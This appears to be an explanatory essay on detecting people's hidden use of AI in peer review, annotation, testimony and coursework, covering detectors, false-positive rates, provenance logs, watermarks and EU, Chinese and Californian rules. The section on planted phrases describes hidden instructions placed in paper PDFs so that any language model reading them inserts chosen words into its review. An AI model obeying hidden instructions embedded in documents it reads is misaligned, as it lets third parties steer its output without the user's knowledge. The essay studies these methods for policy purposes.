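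Paying annotators to agree with each other would reward chatbot use, because two people who paste a question into the same chatbot agree more often than two who think about it. Zhang and colleagues instead have the buyer ask a language model the same questions and group them by the model's answer. Within each group, an annotator earns a point for matching another annotator's answer to the same question, and loses a point for matching that annotator's answer to a different question. The penalty cancels the points that two annotators would earn by both giving the model's answer every time.

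Suppose the model has labelled a large group of comments as toxic. Careful human readers think 60% of them are toxic and the rest are jokes or sarcasm, and any two careful readers agree on 80% of the comments. A reviewer who copies the model's labels calls all of them toxic.

| Pair of annotators | Same answer on the same comment | Same answer on different comments | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two careful readers | 80% | 52% | 0.28 |
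| A careful reader and a copyist | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Two copyists | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The 52% is the chance that two careful readers match by luck, either because both say toxic (0.6 × 0.6) or both say not toxic (0.4 × 0.4). The copyists would have earned the most under simple agreement, but here they earn nothing, as would someone who answered at random.

Real chatbots vary their answers, so the cancellation is imperfect. Zhang and colleagues found that two sets of answers from one model still resembled each other after accounting for a third set. Their guarantee therefore requires that, once the model's answers are taken into account, two people agree with each other more closely than a person agrees with a chatbot or one chatbot agrees with another. In their data, this held when the buyer and the copyists used the same model, but less dependably when they used different ones. The buyer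 therefore needs a good guess at which model the copyists used, but doesn't need to know who copied.

To test the scoring, Zhang and colleagues took real sets of labels, in which people had judged social media comments or chosen between two chatbot answers, and replaced some of the annotators with simulated cheats. Some cheats copied GPT-4, and others answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label. An original annotator outscored a cheat 85% to 94% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 60% to 80% when scored by simple agreement. The advantage over the best older method was large for choosing between chatbot answers (85% against 70%) but tiny for labelling hateful comments (85% against 84%).

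Those rates are good enough to judge the quality of a whole dataset, but risky as grounds for refusing one person's pay, since some real annotators scored below the average cheater. The scoring also does not measure honesty. Someone who reads every comment carefully but happens to agree with the model is scored as adding no information, and earns as little as someone who copies its answers. An annotator who thinks first and then mixes in the chatbot's answer can defeat the guarantee. As models predict human labels more closely, people will also have less information left to add and be paid for.

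### When the source is part of the evidence

All of these tests assess whether the work is good or the person is capable. Sometimes a reviewer also needs to know whose words or judgement the document contains.

Testimony is the clearest case. A witness statement counts as evidence because it reports what a person saw and remembers. If a chatbot wrote the statement from the police file, every checkable detail could be correct, but the statement would be worthless as confirmation of the file because it was drawn from it. Cross-examination tests the witness directly, but many witnesses never face it, and AI-written preparation can undermine it, as in the British trial that stopped for that reason. Holding the signer responsible doesn't solve the problem, because a witness can sincerely confirm that the statement is true without being able to say which parts she would have remembered unaided.

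Personal statements depend on their source in a similar way. The police officer's Copilot account of a victim's suffering was based on a real interview, so a fact-check might have found nothing wrong with it. A judge reads such a statement to learn how the crime affected the victim, and the emphasis is part of that information. Much the same applies when an admissions tutor reads an applicant's account of why she wants to study medicine. Interviewing her would help, but the interview would replace the statement as evidence rather than confirm it.

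Some judgements have no right answer to check them against. A peer reviewer decides whether a result is interesting enough to publish, and a police officer decides whether a case is worth pursuing. The annotators' scoring method works without a right answer only because several people answer the same question many times over. An editor usually has just two or three reports on a paper, and a single officer decides whether to pursue a suspect. A reviewer or officer who simply adopted a model's verdict may still give sensible reasons for it and defend them well under questioning. Even if nothing in the review is wrong, the editor, who could have asked the model herself, did not get the specialist's opinion she wanted.

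## The case for detecting hidden use and punishing it

An editor who wants a specialist's own opinion can forbid peer reviewers to use chatbots, but a ban that nobody enforces rewards the people who ignore it. If two reviewers promise not to use a chatbot, one might spend four hours on a paper while the other pastes it into a chatbot and submits the answer ten minutes later. When the editor never checks, the second reviewer saves almost four hours at no risk. Disclosure rules have the same weakness, so supporters of detection want to make concealment the riskier choice.

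The organisers of NeurIPS tried this in 2026 with the conference's position papers, which argue for a point of view. They required people to write the final text themselves, using AI only for copy-editing and similar changes, and to declare how they had used it. So many papers seemed to break the rule that the organisers no longer thought declarations were enough and also relied on a detector. In a post about the results, NeurIPS (2026) argues that authors who submit AI-generated text leave reviewers to verify it.

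### From a text to an accusation

Many free detectors measure how predictable a text is, using a language model to estimate how likely each word was given the words before it. Models tend to write likely words, so a long run of them counts as a sign of AI. (The usual measure, perplexity, is low when a text is predictable.) Commercial detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero are instead trained on huge numbers of human texts and AI-written counterparts, and learn whatever features separate them. Both kinds of detector produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold for accusing a writer. A lower threshold catches more AI text but also leads to more false accusations.

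Pangram, which NeurIPS used, normally splits a document into windows of 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each contains AI text. It flags a window if that probability is above 0.75. The document's score is the share of its windows that Pangram flags, so a 6,000-word paper with 18 flagged windows out of 20 scores 90%. This doesn't mean AI wrote 90% of the words, since a flagged window may be only partly AI text.

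Of the 969 position papers, 273 scored 100%. The organisers then repeated the test with windows of about 100 words, which locate AI text more precisely but miss more of it, and acted on 301 papers:

| Score | Further grounds | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | Rejected | 77 |
| 80% or more | An author had submitted several papers alone, or had another paper rejected | Rejected | 79 |
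| 50% or more | The authors denied using AI or declared nothing | Rejected | 22 |
| 80% to 90% | None | Asked to prove compliance, for example with a version history | 123 |

The rule for scores between 50% and 80% gave authors a reason to be honest. A paper that scored 60% was usually safe if its author had declared her AI use, but was rejected if she had denied it.

The organisers had some evidence that they were not accusing innocent authors. None of 159 papers from a 2022 conference, held before ChatGPT's release, scored 50% or more. They also had a language model edit ten passages in ways the policy allowed, and Pangram flagged none of the results. But ten passages are too few to establish a low false positive rate. A detector that wrongly flagged a quarter of such passages would still flag none of the ten about 6% of the time.

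### When most of the accused are innocent

Even a fairly accurate detector can accuse mostly innocent people if violations are rare. Suppose a conference checks 10,000 reviews with a detector that catches 60% of violations (its sensitivity) and has a 1% false positive rate. If 1% of the reviews break the rule, there are 100 violations and 9,900 honest reviews. The detector flags 60 of the violators, but it also flags 99 innocent people. If 20% of the reviews break the rule, the same detector produces a very different list:

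| Share of reviews that break the rule | Violators flagged | Violators missed | Innocent people flagged | Innocent share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | 40 | 99 | 62% |
| 20% | 1,200 | 800 | 80 | 6% |

Among the people the detector flags, violators outnumber the innocent only if more than about 1.6% of reviews break the rule. Organisers usually don't know whether that many do, because people hide their AI use.

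The number of innocent people accused depends heavily on the detector's threshold. With a false positive rate of 0.01%, the detector would flag about one innocent person in either case. In *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026) imagine 20,000 submissions, of which 200 break the rule, and a detector that catches 160 of those. Loosening the threshold so that the false positive rate rises from 1% to 5% would increase the number of innocent people accused from 198 to 990 and catch at most 40 more violators.

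Washington State University cancelled its AI detection contract after doing similar arithmetic, according to Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026). The university's memo estimated that the detector had wrongly flagged almost 1,500 of nearly 150,000 assignments in one term. It reached this figure by assuming a 1% false positive rate across all the assignments, not by counting students who had been cleared. At 0.01%, the estimate would have been 15. The university also had a more direct reason for doubt, because a third of the AI cases that reached its hearing boards between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible", with the detector as the only evidence. AFP's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026) reports that other American universities are also turning away from detectors.

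### What recent tests found

Vendors claim error rates far below 1%. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) lists claims including 99.98% accuracy on AI-generated text for Pangram and a 0.08% false positive rate for GPTZero. Independent tests come closest to these figures on texts written entirely by a person or entirely by a model. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that neither detector flagged any of 200 human texts, although a detector with a 1% false positive rate would have a 13% chance of the same result. Accuracy also varies between detectors. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) reports overall accuracies of 98.2% for Pangram, 90.9% for GPTZero and 89.7% for Originality.ai, a third commercial detector, which did no better than the best free one.

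Text that a person and a model produced together is much harder. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested five detectors on 50,156 peer reviews. They started with human reviews from 2017 or earlier and had language models produce others with varying amounts of human input. These are the shares that the two commercial detectors labelled "AI" in the harder part of the collection, which used newer models and more varied prompts:

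| How the review came about | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it alone | 0% | 1.0% |
| A person wrote it and a model polished the language | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| A model expanded a person's key points | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| A model wrote it from a basic prompt | 97.0% | 96.0% |

The best of the free detectors caught only about 70% of the reviews that a model wrote without human input.

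Many conferences allow reviewers to polish their language with AI, and at those conferences an "AI" label on a polished review is a false accusation. NeurIPS 2025 had more than 75,000 reviews. If a third of them had been polished human reviews, a 3% error rate would have meant about 750 false accusations. Pangram and GPTZero can also label a text "mixed". When Saha and colleagues counted that label too, Pangram flagged about a quarter of the polished reviews and GPTZero flagged about nine in ten. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers counted "mixed" labels and accepted less confident results.

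Some reviewers who meant only to polish their text may have broken the rule by accident. Saha and colleagues found that models often added new points to a review if the prompt included the paper or lacked an instruction to preserve the content. The detector Pangram flagged those reviews more often. The results also cast doubt on an estimate by Pangram's maker, which Naito cites, that 21% of reviews at ICLR 2026 were fully AI-generated. That figure probably includes many reviews in which a person supplied the main points.

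A 3% error rate for reviews does not imply the same rate for papers. Most reviews fit in a single window, whereas NeurIPS rejected papers only if Pangram had flagged at least half of their windows. If a paper had 20 windows and the errors were independent, the chance of ten or more false flags would be less than one in ten billion. But an author's style runs through the whole paper, so an error in one window may make errors in the others more likely, and Saha and colleagues had no data on how much more likely.

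Accuracy also depends on which model wrote the text. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 versions of models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite scientific abstracts published before ChatGPT. The detector Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts. But it labelled 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites as fully human, and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a recent Meta model. It also missed 45% of rewrites in the health sciences, compared with 27% in the social sciences. A rule-breaker's chance of being caught would therefore depend partly on their field and which chatbot they used.

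Keeping a detector up to date is difficult. Nakajima and Mizuno found that a detector they trained on Meta's earlier models caught only 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Running a separate detector for each of the 23 versions caught nearly everything, but together the detectors falsely flagged 11.9% of human abstracts, even though each alone flagged about 1%. A single detector trained on all 23 versions kept false flags below 1% but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

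*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, November 2026) reported better results from simply asking general-purpose models whether AI had written a text. A researcher at Pangram's maker co-wrote it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts, the same share as the newest version of Pangram. Of 9,687 human texts, Carbon wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. This is compatible with Nakajima and Mizuno's findings, because they used an older version of Pangram on human abstracts that a model had rewritten. Such mixed texts were also the hardest in the newer test. When a model had written or edited the prose but a person had supplied the ideas, the best performer, Claude Fable 5.2, recognised the AI prose 81% of the time.

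Desai and colleagues also asked the models who had come up with the ideas, which comes closer to distinguishing delegation from assistance. Fable 5.2 was right 97% of the time. It also caught 98% of AI ideas that people had put into their own words, while the other leading models caught only 30% to 80%, but these examples came from a collection of stories. An editor who relies on this method may also learn who wrote an anonymous text when she doesn't want to know. Fable 5.2 correctly identified who wrote 55% of 15,000 anonymous peer reviews that had never been public.

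### People who write in a second language

A common objection to detectors is that they discriminate against people who write English as a second language. The evidence dates from 2023, when Liang and colleagues tested seven popular detectors on essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. According to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), the detectors labelled more than half of those essays as AI-generated but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays that all seven detectors flagged had especially low perplexity, probably because writers with small vocabularies choose more predictable words. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the detectors flagged far fewer of them.

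Turnitin, whose detector many universities have used, responded that it had found a significant gap only in texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). The paper raises a similar concern about autistic writers, but the evidence for it is still anecdotal.

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 free detectors on manuscripts by non-native academics from before ChatGPT. The false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. A detector that flags every manuscript probably has a badly chosen threshold, and the study had no manuscripts by native speakers to show whether they would have fared better. But Park and colleagues could compare each manuscript with a version that a native speaker had professionally edited. Editing reduced one detector's false positive rate from 16.7% to 7.6% and raised another's from 19.9% to 27.3%,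 although people had written both versions. (One of the researchers works for the company that did the editing.)

The 2023 finding is therefore a good reason to distrust the detectors of that time and some free ones today. It is weak evidence against the best current detectors, since a detector that flags none of 9,687 human texts can't be flagging half the texts by any group that wrote a large share of them. People writing in a second language probably still face a smaller disadvantage, because they have the most reason to use AI for polishing or translation, and Saha and colleagues found that both can lead to false accusations.

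### Planted phrases

An editor can also catch AI use without judging anyone's style. Conference organisers can hide an instruction in a paper where a language model will read it but people won't see it. The instruction tells the model to put certain words in its answer. If those words appear in a review, the reviewer almost certainly gave the paper to a model and copied some of what it wrote. A watermark in the model's output can serve a similar purpose, but it requires the developer's cooperation.

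*Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) explains why the organisers should choose the words at random. If they looked for expressions that models tend to overuse, they would repeatedly accuse people who naturally write that way. Human style also changes, partly because people read so much AI text. With a random choice, the risk of a false match depends on the number of possible phrases and hardly at all on how a reviewer writes. One version planted an invented citation with a random surname and year, drawn from 109,989 combinations. Models included it in 98.6% of their reviews on average.

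ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, used this method in 2026. Its reviewers worked under either Policy A, which banned language models entirely, or Policy B, which allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. The organisers assigned Policy A only to people who had chosen it or said they would accept either. The organisers' own account, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), describes how they compiled a list of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They then hid an instruction in the paper's PDF telling any language model to use both in its review.

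The chance of drawing any particular pair is less than one in ten billion. The chance of a false match is somewhat higher, because a review written by hand may contain several phrases from the list. If it contains six, the chance that both of the paper's phrases are among them is about one in a billion (6/170,000 × 5/169,999). Across 80,000 such reviews, the chance of any false match would be about one in 12,000. The organisers calculated a similar figure, 0.0001, for the reviews that Policy A covered. By comparison, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.01% would wrongly flag about eight of 80,000 human reviews.

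The phrases appeared in 795 Policy A reviews by 506 reviewers. A person checked every flag, in case a reviewer had only mentioned the hidden instruction. The organisers then deleted the 795 reviews. They also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool, along with all their reviews, because more than half of each person's reviews contained the phrases. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, authors who had to review other papers in order to submit their own. The organisers rejected the 497 papers that depended on these reviewers, about 2% of all submissions. The rejections also affected co-authors, whether or not they knew about the AI use.

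The organisers thought the method caught only careless copying, in which a reviewer gives the PDF to a model and pastes the answer into the review. Even then, models sometimes ignored the hidden instruction, although most followed it more than 80% of the time in tests. The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews, but that total includes reviews under Policy B, so the share among Policy A reviews must have been higher. The true rate of violations was probably higher still, since *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found that 22.5% of surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted to using a language model. The method misses many violators, but almost everyone it flags has broken the rule, because false matches are so unlikely.

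NeurIPS also planted phrases in 2026, and some reviewers objected. Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, told The Transmitter (*Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, 2026) that he had initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the hidden instruction. He changed his mind after finding a similar one in a second paper. Auer argues that treating reviewers as suspects damages the trust that peer review depends on. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, says that researchers overwhelmingly supported it because they were tired of copied AI reviews. NeurIPS reportedly used phrases such as "The claims of the paper", which a person could easily write. NeurIPS would match ICML's low risk of false accusations only if it also drew its phrases at random from a long list.

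Teachers can also plant instructions in assignments that tell a chatbot to include a marker in its answer. Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless (2026), in *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses*, built a tool for this and tried it on 13 model set-ups. Six never produced the marker, so a missing marker is very weak evidence that a student didn't use AI. A match is strong circumstantial evidence that someone pasted the assignment into a chatbot and copied the answer, but whether this was cheating depends on what the teacher allowed. The tool also includes an instruction for the chatbot to remind students to use their own words and disclose any AI help, and teachers can't turn that reminder off.

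### Testing whether someone broke the rule

ICML's evidence was convincing partly because Policy A clearly banned the conduct it exposed. Under Policy B, a planted phrase in a review would not have proved a violation by itself, since reviewers were allowed to show papers to a model and have it polish their reviews.

Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia argue that detection should always start from the rule. An ordinary detector tests whether a person or an AI wrote the text. They would instead compare these two hypotheses:

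- H₀: the work came from a process that the policy permits for this role and task.
- H₁: the work came from a process that the policy prohibits.

Suppose one reviewer writes a full review and has a model correct the English, as most conferences allow. Another pastes a confidential paper into a public chatbot to help her understand it, which many conferences forbid, and then writes the whole review herself. An ordinary detector would be more likely to flag the first review, although only the second reviewer broke the rules.

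Under this proposal, before it looks at any case, a conference would have to decide what it permits, what evidence it will keep and how many false accusations it will tolerate. A report might then give a 38% probability that a model drafted the review against the rules, and note that such estimates are unreliable for reviews under 300 words. The accused could challenge that, whereas a bare score of 0.87 gives them nothing to answer. The conference would first ask for clarification of a suspicious result, and it would not punish anyone because of a score alone. By that standard, NeurIPS was wrong to reject 77 papers for their scores without the usual right of appeal. The NeurIPS organisers argue that authors who use AI heavily should carry the burden of proof, because the research community doesn't have the resources to investigate every borderline case.

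The false positive rate depends on the conference's rule. Pangram labels 3.1% of AI-polished reviews as AI and 74.7% as human. If the conference allows polishing, the "AI" labels are false positives. If it bans AI completely, those labels are correct and the "human" labels are false negatives. The overall false positive rate can also understate the risk to reviewers who polish. Suppose polishing is allowed, one honest reviewer in ten does it, and the detector never flags the other nine. The overall rate is then about 0.3%, but the rate for those who polish is 3.1%.

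Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia concede that their proposal is hard to carry out, because policies are vague, people conceal which tools they used, and records of how someone worked can invade their privacy. A review that a model only polished may also read like one it wrote entirely, and then no analysis of the text can separate them. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia therefore want conferences to use disclosures, edit histories and tool logs alongside text analysis. If a trustworthy log shows exactly what happened, nobody needs to estimate from the prose how likely it is that a model wrote the review.

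### Does the threat of detection change behaviour?

Evidence from plagiarism checks suggests that punishment can also deter people whom no detector would catch. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026) cites a study of medical students in which plagiarism fell from 21% to 2% after checking software and penalties were introduced. At the University of Botswana, warning students about the software reduced plagiarism only from 20.5% to 16.2%.

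Tabach then tested a warning about AI detection. Twenty-one people wrote short opinion pieces about remote work with a chatbot available, and 12 saw a notice that an AI detection tool would analyse what they submitted. The notice did not reduce AI use overall. Most people in both groups pasted in at least one of the chatbot's answers almost word for word. The warned writers spent about two minutes longer on each piece and exchanged more messages with the chatbot, although a few didn't use it at all.

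Next, 251 judges compared pairs of pieces, one from each group, and chose the one they thought a human had written. They chose the warned writer's piece in 54.13% of 1,999 comparisons. Tabach calculates that chance alone would very rarely produce this result, but the calculation treats every comparison as independent, even though the judges read the same 41 pieces repeatedly. Without the two pieces by one warned writer who never used the chatbot, the figure falls to about 52%.

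The experiment had too few writers to rule out a moderate deterrent effect. It also didn't ban AI or penalize its use, so the warned writers had much less to fear than an ICML reviewer who could have a paper rejected.

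## The case for recording how work was made

A detector uses the finished text to estimate how someone produced it. Supporters of provenance records would rather collect evidence, such as the officer's instructions to Copilot in *R v Gibson*, while the work is under way. This evidence doesn't depend on the signer's honesty, on how many other people break the rules, or on whether someone's English resembles a model's. It can also clear an honest author whom a detector has flagged.

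Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia distinguish four levels of evidence that a conference might have, each leaving less to guess than the one before: the text alone, the text with a detailed disclosure, the text with provenance and tool records, and a nearly complete view of how the author worked. Few real records come close to the fourth level, and different kinds of record omit different things.

### Edit histories and writing logs

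Google Docs and Microsoft Word can save earlier versions of a document as its author works. They store this history in the author's account, which often belongs to her school or employer. A writing log is more detailed and may record every keystroke, pause and paste.

These records show how a text grew. An essay written over nine days, with paragraphs that the student moved, cut and rewrote, looks very different from 1,500 words pasted in at once. Neither history shows where the words came from. A student can read a chatbot's 1,500-word essay on her phone and type it into the document in less than 40 minutes, at 40 words a minute. Steady typing with no revisions would look odd, but she could spread the work over several evenings. Some programs also type a prepared text into a document at a human pace, with pauses and corrections.

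A large paste can also have an innocent explanation, since some people dictate or draft in another program. An edit history is therefore more useful for supporting an honest author than for proving that someone cheated, and it helps only those who kept one. When NeurIPS asked for proof that 123 papers had followed its rules, authors who had saved over their drafts were at a disadvantage whether or not they had used AI.

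### Logs from approved AI tools

A log kept by the AI tool can show who used the tool, when, what they asked for and what came back. The requests "correct the English in my review" and "write a review of this paper" may lead to similar prose, but the log can show which one the reviewer made. The organisation that runs the tool usually holds the log.

NeurIPS 2026 let peer reviewers use only a language model it had approved, and only on papers where it allowed AI. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia see three advantages in this. The conference gets a record of the model's use without monitoring anyone's own computer, and the confidential paper stays within a system the conference trusts. The record also makes other evidence easier to interpret. If a review reads like a model's work but the approved tool has no record of it, the reviewer probably used a different tool.

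If West Midlands Police had kept searchable records of its staff's Copilot use, someone could have looked up the invented West Ham match before the chief constable told MPs that his force did not use AI. But a log of Copilot's answer would not have shown whether anyone had checked it. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia also found no conference that yet treats tool logs as evidence under a published procedure that states a tolerance for false accusations and lets the accused contest them.

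AI companies could keep such records for everyone. Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI Generated Content* describes an early European proposal under which a company might log its model's output, or store a fingerprint of it (a short code computed from the text), and later confirm that a passage came from its system. The person who submitted the text would not need to cooperate. But the scheme would make millions of private conversations searchable in some form, and each company could check only for text from its own models.

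### Signed metadata

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, maintains a standard for attaching a signed history to a file. The program that creates the file writes a list of statements, such as "an AI model generated this image". It computes a code from the file's contents and signs the code and the statements with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone has altered the contents or the statements, the check fails. When another program edits the file, it can add its own signed entry.

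A valid signature proves which key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the signed statements are true. A missing signature doesn't show that a person made the work, because most files have no signature and a screenshot doesn't keep the original file's metadata.

That weakness is worse for writing than for pictures. Copying a paragraph from a chatbot into an email transfers only the words. A lawyer's PDF could carry signed metadata, but the metadata would typically identify the program that produced the PDF, not the chatbot she had pasted half the argument from.

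### Labels on code changes

Programmers already keep unusually good records. A version-control system such as Git stores the exact lines of every change to a program, along with the date, the submitter's name and a short message. An engineer can state in the message that she used AI, and some coding tools add such a line automatically. The employer or open-source project holds this history, and code reviewers can read it.

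A label that an AI coding tool adds to a change is a provenance record, while one the engineer types herself is a disclosure that depends on her honesty. She can delete either before she submits the change. Even an accurate label usually omits which lines the AI wrote and whether anyone tested them, and Git attributes every line to the engineer.

### Watermarks in text

A watermark survives copying because it lies in the choice of words. In a design that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the model's software uses a secret key and the previous word to divide the vocabulary into two halves before it chooses each new word. It then makes words from one half, the favoured ones, slightly more likely. The division changes at every step, so a reader notices nothing. Someone with the key can reconstruct each division and count how many favoured words the text contains. (Real systems count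 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

A person who doesn't know the key will use favoured words about half the time. In a text of *n* words, the tester expects *n*/2 of them, with a standard deviation of √(*n*/4), and computes how far the count lies above that:

z = (favoured words − n/2) / √(n/4)

If 130 of 200 words are favoured, z = (130 − 100)/√50, or about 4.2. Flagging texts that score at least that high would wrongly flag about one human text in 75,000. In a 50-word text, the same 65% rate gives a z of only about 2.1, and flagging at that score would wrongly flag about one human text in 60.

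Editing weakens the mark in a similar way. If a student rewrites half of the 200 words, her own words will be favoured about half the time, which brings the overall rate down to 57.5%:

| Text | Favoured words | z | Human texts that score as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words, unedited | 65% | 4.2 | 1 in 75,000 |
| 50 words, unedited | 65% | 2.1 | 1 in 60 |
| 200 words, half rewritten | 57.5% | 2.1 | 1 in 50 |
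| 800 words, half rewritten | 57.5% | 4.2 | 1 in 80,000 |

If a writer rewrites half the text, the tester needs four times as many words to be equally sure. Each division of the vocabulary depends on the previous word, so changing one word also spoils the test for the next. Replacing every fourth word can therefore weaken the test as much as rewriting half the text.

Some text is hard to mark as AI-generated. When a model quotes a statute or writes a line of code, often only one next word is right, and the marking software can't favour another without introducing an error. For similar reasons, *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza nei contenuti generati* (2025), the first draft of the EU's code of practice on marking, asked for advice on marking software code and very short texts.

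A missing watermark does not prove that a person wrote the text. If the tester requires a z-score of at least 4, about four in ten unedited 200-word texts from this model will fall below the threshold by chance. The writer may also have used a model without a watermark, had a second model paraphrase the output, or run an open model on her own computer with the watermark switched off. Suppose 40 of 100 essays are AI-written and the watermark is detectable in half of those. Of the 80 essays without a detectable watermark, 20 are AI-written, so a clean result lowers the chance that an essay is AI-written only from 40% to 25%.

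A strong watermark is much better evidence, but it shows only that a particular company's model produced much of the wording, not who asked for the text or what they asked for. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia point out that a watermark settles nothing if the rules allow model-written prose, though it settles a great deal if they forbid it.

### What the law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer AI systems to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read. They must also provide a way to detect the marks. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, but *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) gave systems already on the market until 2 December, so the duty now covers older chatbots as well as new ones. A company that breaches it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide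 turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for smaller firms.

The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain what this covers. Providers don't have to mark grammar corrections, minor polishing or translations, but they must mark summaries and rewriting that changes a text's style, structure and meaning. This is fairly close to the line between assistance and delegation. However, the guidelines don't forbid providers from marking polished text too, so a teacher who finds a mark can't assume that the student delegated the essay. The duty also excludes source code and its comments.

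Providers also don't have to keep a full history of how a text was made. The guidelines tell them not to process information about the text's creator for marking. This protects users' privacy, but a manager can't tell from the mark alone which employee used the chatbot.

A second duty applies to deployers, the organisations and professionals who use AI systems. They must visibly label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. This duty doesn't cover most of the people who hand AI work to a reviewer. The guidelines give students' homework as an example of personal use, which the Act doesn't cover, and they don't treat an employee acting under her employer's control as a separate deployer. They also exclude internal documents, professional correspondence and a consultant's advice to a client, because these aren't published.

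Even published text needs no label if someone has reviewed its substance and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. The guidelines mention academic peer review as one such check, but their account of this exception doesn't require anyone to tell the peer reviewer about the AI. The exception therefore depends on human review to protect readers, although hidden AI use makes that review less reliable.

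Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories of the relevant part. According to *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a summary by the law firm Freshfields, the final code requires a watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. The code accepts a single layer of marking for such text because it can't carry metadata, and leaves logging and fingerprinting optional.

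A teacher may still find the marks hard to use. The companies have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together, and until then she might have to try them one by one. PLMJ, another law firm, reports that the code allows only specialists to use watermark detection on free-form text, because this detection is less reliable than other methods. The restriction should prevent some careless accusations, but many reviewers who want the test won't be able to use it.

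China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, go further in some respects. Companies that offer AI services must add visible labels to much of what their systems generate, including text, and hidden labels to file metadata. Online platforms must check for the hidden labels and warn readers. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the company must then explain the user's own labelling duties and keep a log for at least six months.

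The Chinese rules also require individuals to declare AI-generated content when they post it on an online platform. This duty generally doesn't cover hidden AI use in an essay handed to a teacher or a memo handed to a manager, because neither is posted. The measures also forbid anyone to remove a label maliciously. That might cover a student who deletes the label from a chatbot's essay before submitting it, depending on what counts as malicious.

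California's law on police reports is narrower, but it applies to the person who signs the report. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 10 October 2025, according to Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 524*, requires every law enforcement agency to have a policy under which a report written wholly or partly with AI records each program used and states prominently that AI helped to write it. The officer must sign the report to certify that they reviewed it and that its facts are true.

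The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with an audit trail that identifies the user and any footage the AI used. If a report says that a suspect reached into his waistband, but the footage shows him reaching toward it, the first draft would show whether the software or the officer introduced the error. Kate Chatfield, who heads the public defenders' association that sponsored the bill, argued in a California State Senate press release that police narratives too often "become the default truth".

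The law has gaps. According to LegiPlex, an earlier version would have required keeping every draft, but the final one requires keeping only the first, so a second AI rewrite could disappear. The definition of AI specifically mentions software that drafts reports from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, so an officer who types notes into an ordinary chatbot could argue that the law doesn't apply. Under the law, a draft is also not the officer's statement, which makes it harder for a defence lawyer to treat a discrepancy between the draft and the final report as the officer changing their story.

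### Surveillance and confidentiality

A writing log detailed enough to expose retyping also records when a student works, how often she gets stuck and every sentence she deleted. An employer could use the same data to measure how fast people type. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia write that a conference which logged its reviewers' keystrokes would have "traded one governance failure for another".

One reply is to let authors keep their own histories and show them only if someone questions their work. This removes most of the surveillance but still leaves some pressure, since a student who refuses to share her history may look guilty. Another reply is to record only what the AI did. California's law does this by preserving the AI's draft and the name of the person who used it, but not the officer's keystrokes. This seems better for most work. A full log of someone's writing is easier to justify in an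 exam, where students already expect supervision, than in a month of coursework or an ordinary office job.

Lawyers have a stronger objection, because their prompts can reveal a client's secrets and their own doubts about the case. But a lawyer can keep a record without filing it with the court. If an invented case appears in her brief, the judge could inspect the relevant part privately. A record of when she opened each cited judgment would reveal even less, since her opponent already has the list of cases. It would also address the court's main question, whether she looked them up.

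### Outside tools and unread records

The most obvious way to defeat a log is to use a different tool. An employee whose company records every Copilot session can open another chatbot on her phone, and the log won't record it. People who want to hide their AI use are therefore the least likely to appear in the log. If managers treat an empty log as proof of unaided work, they may check that work less carefully than they would without a log.

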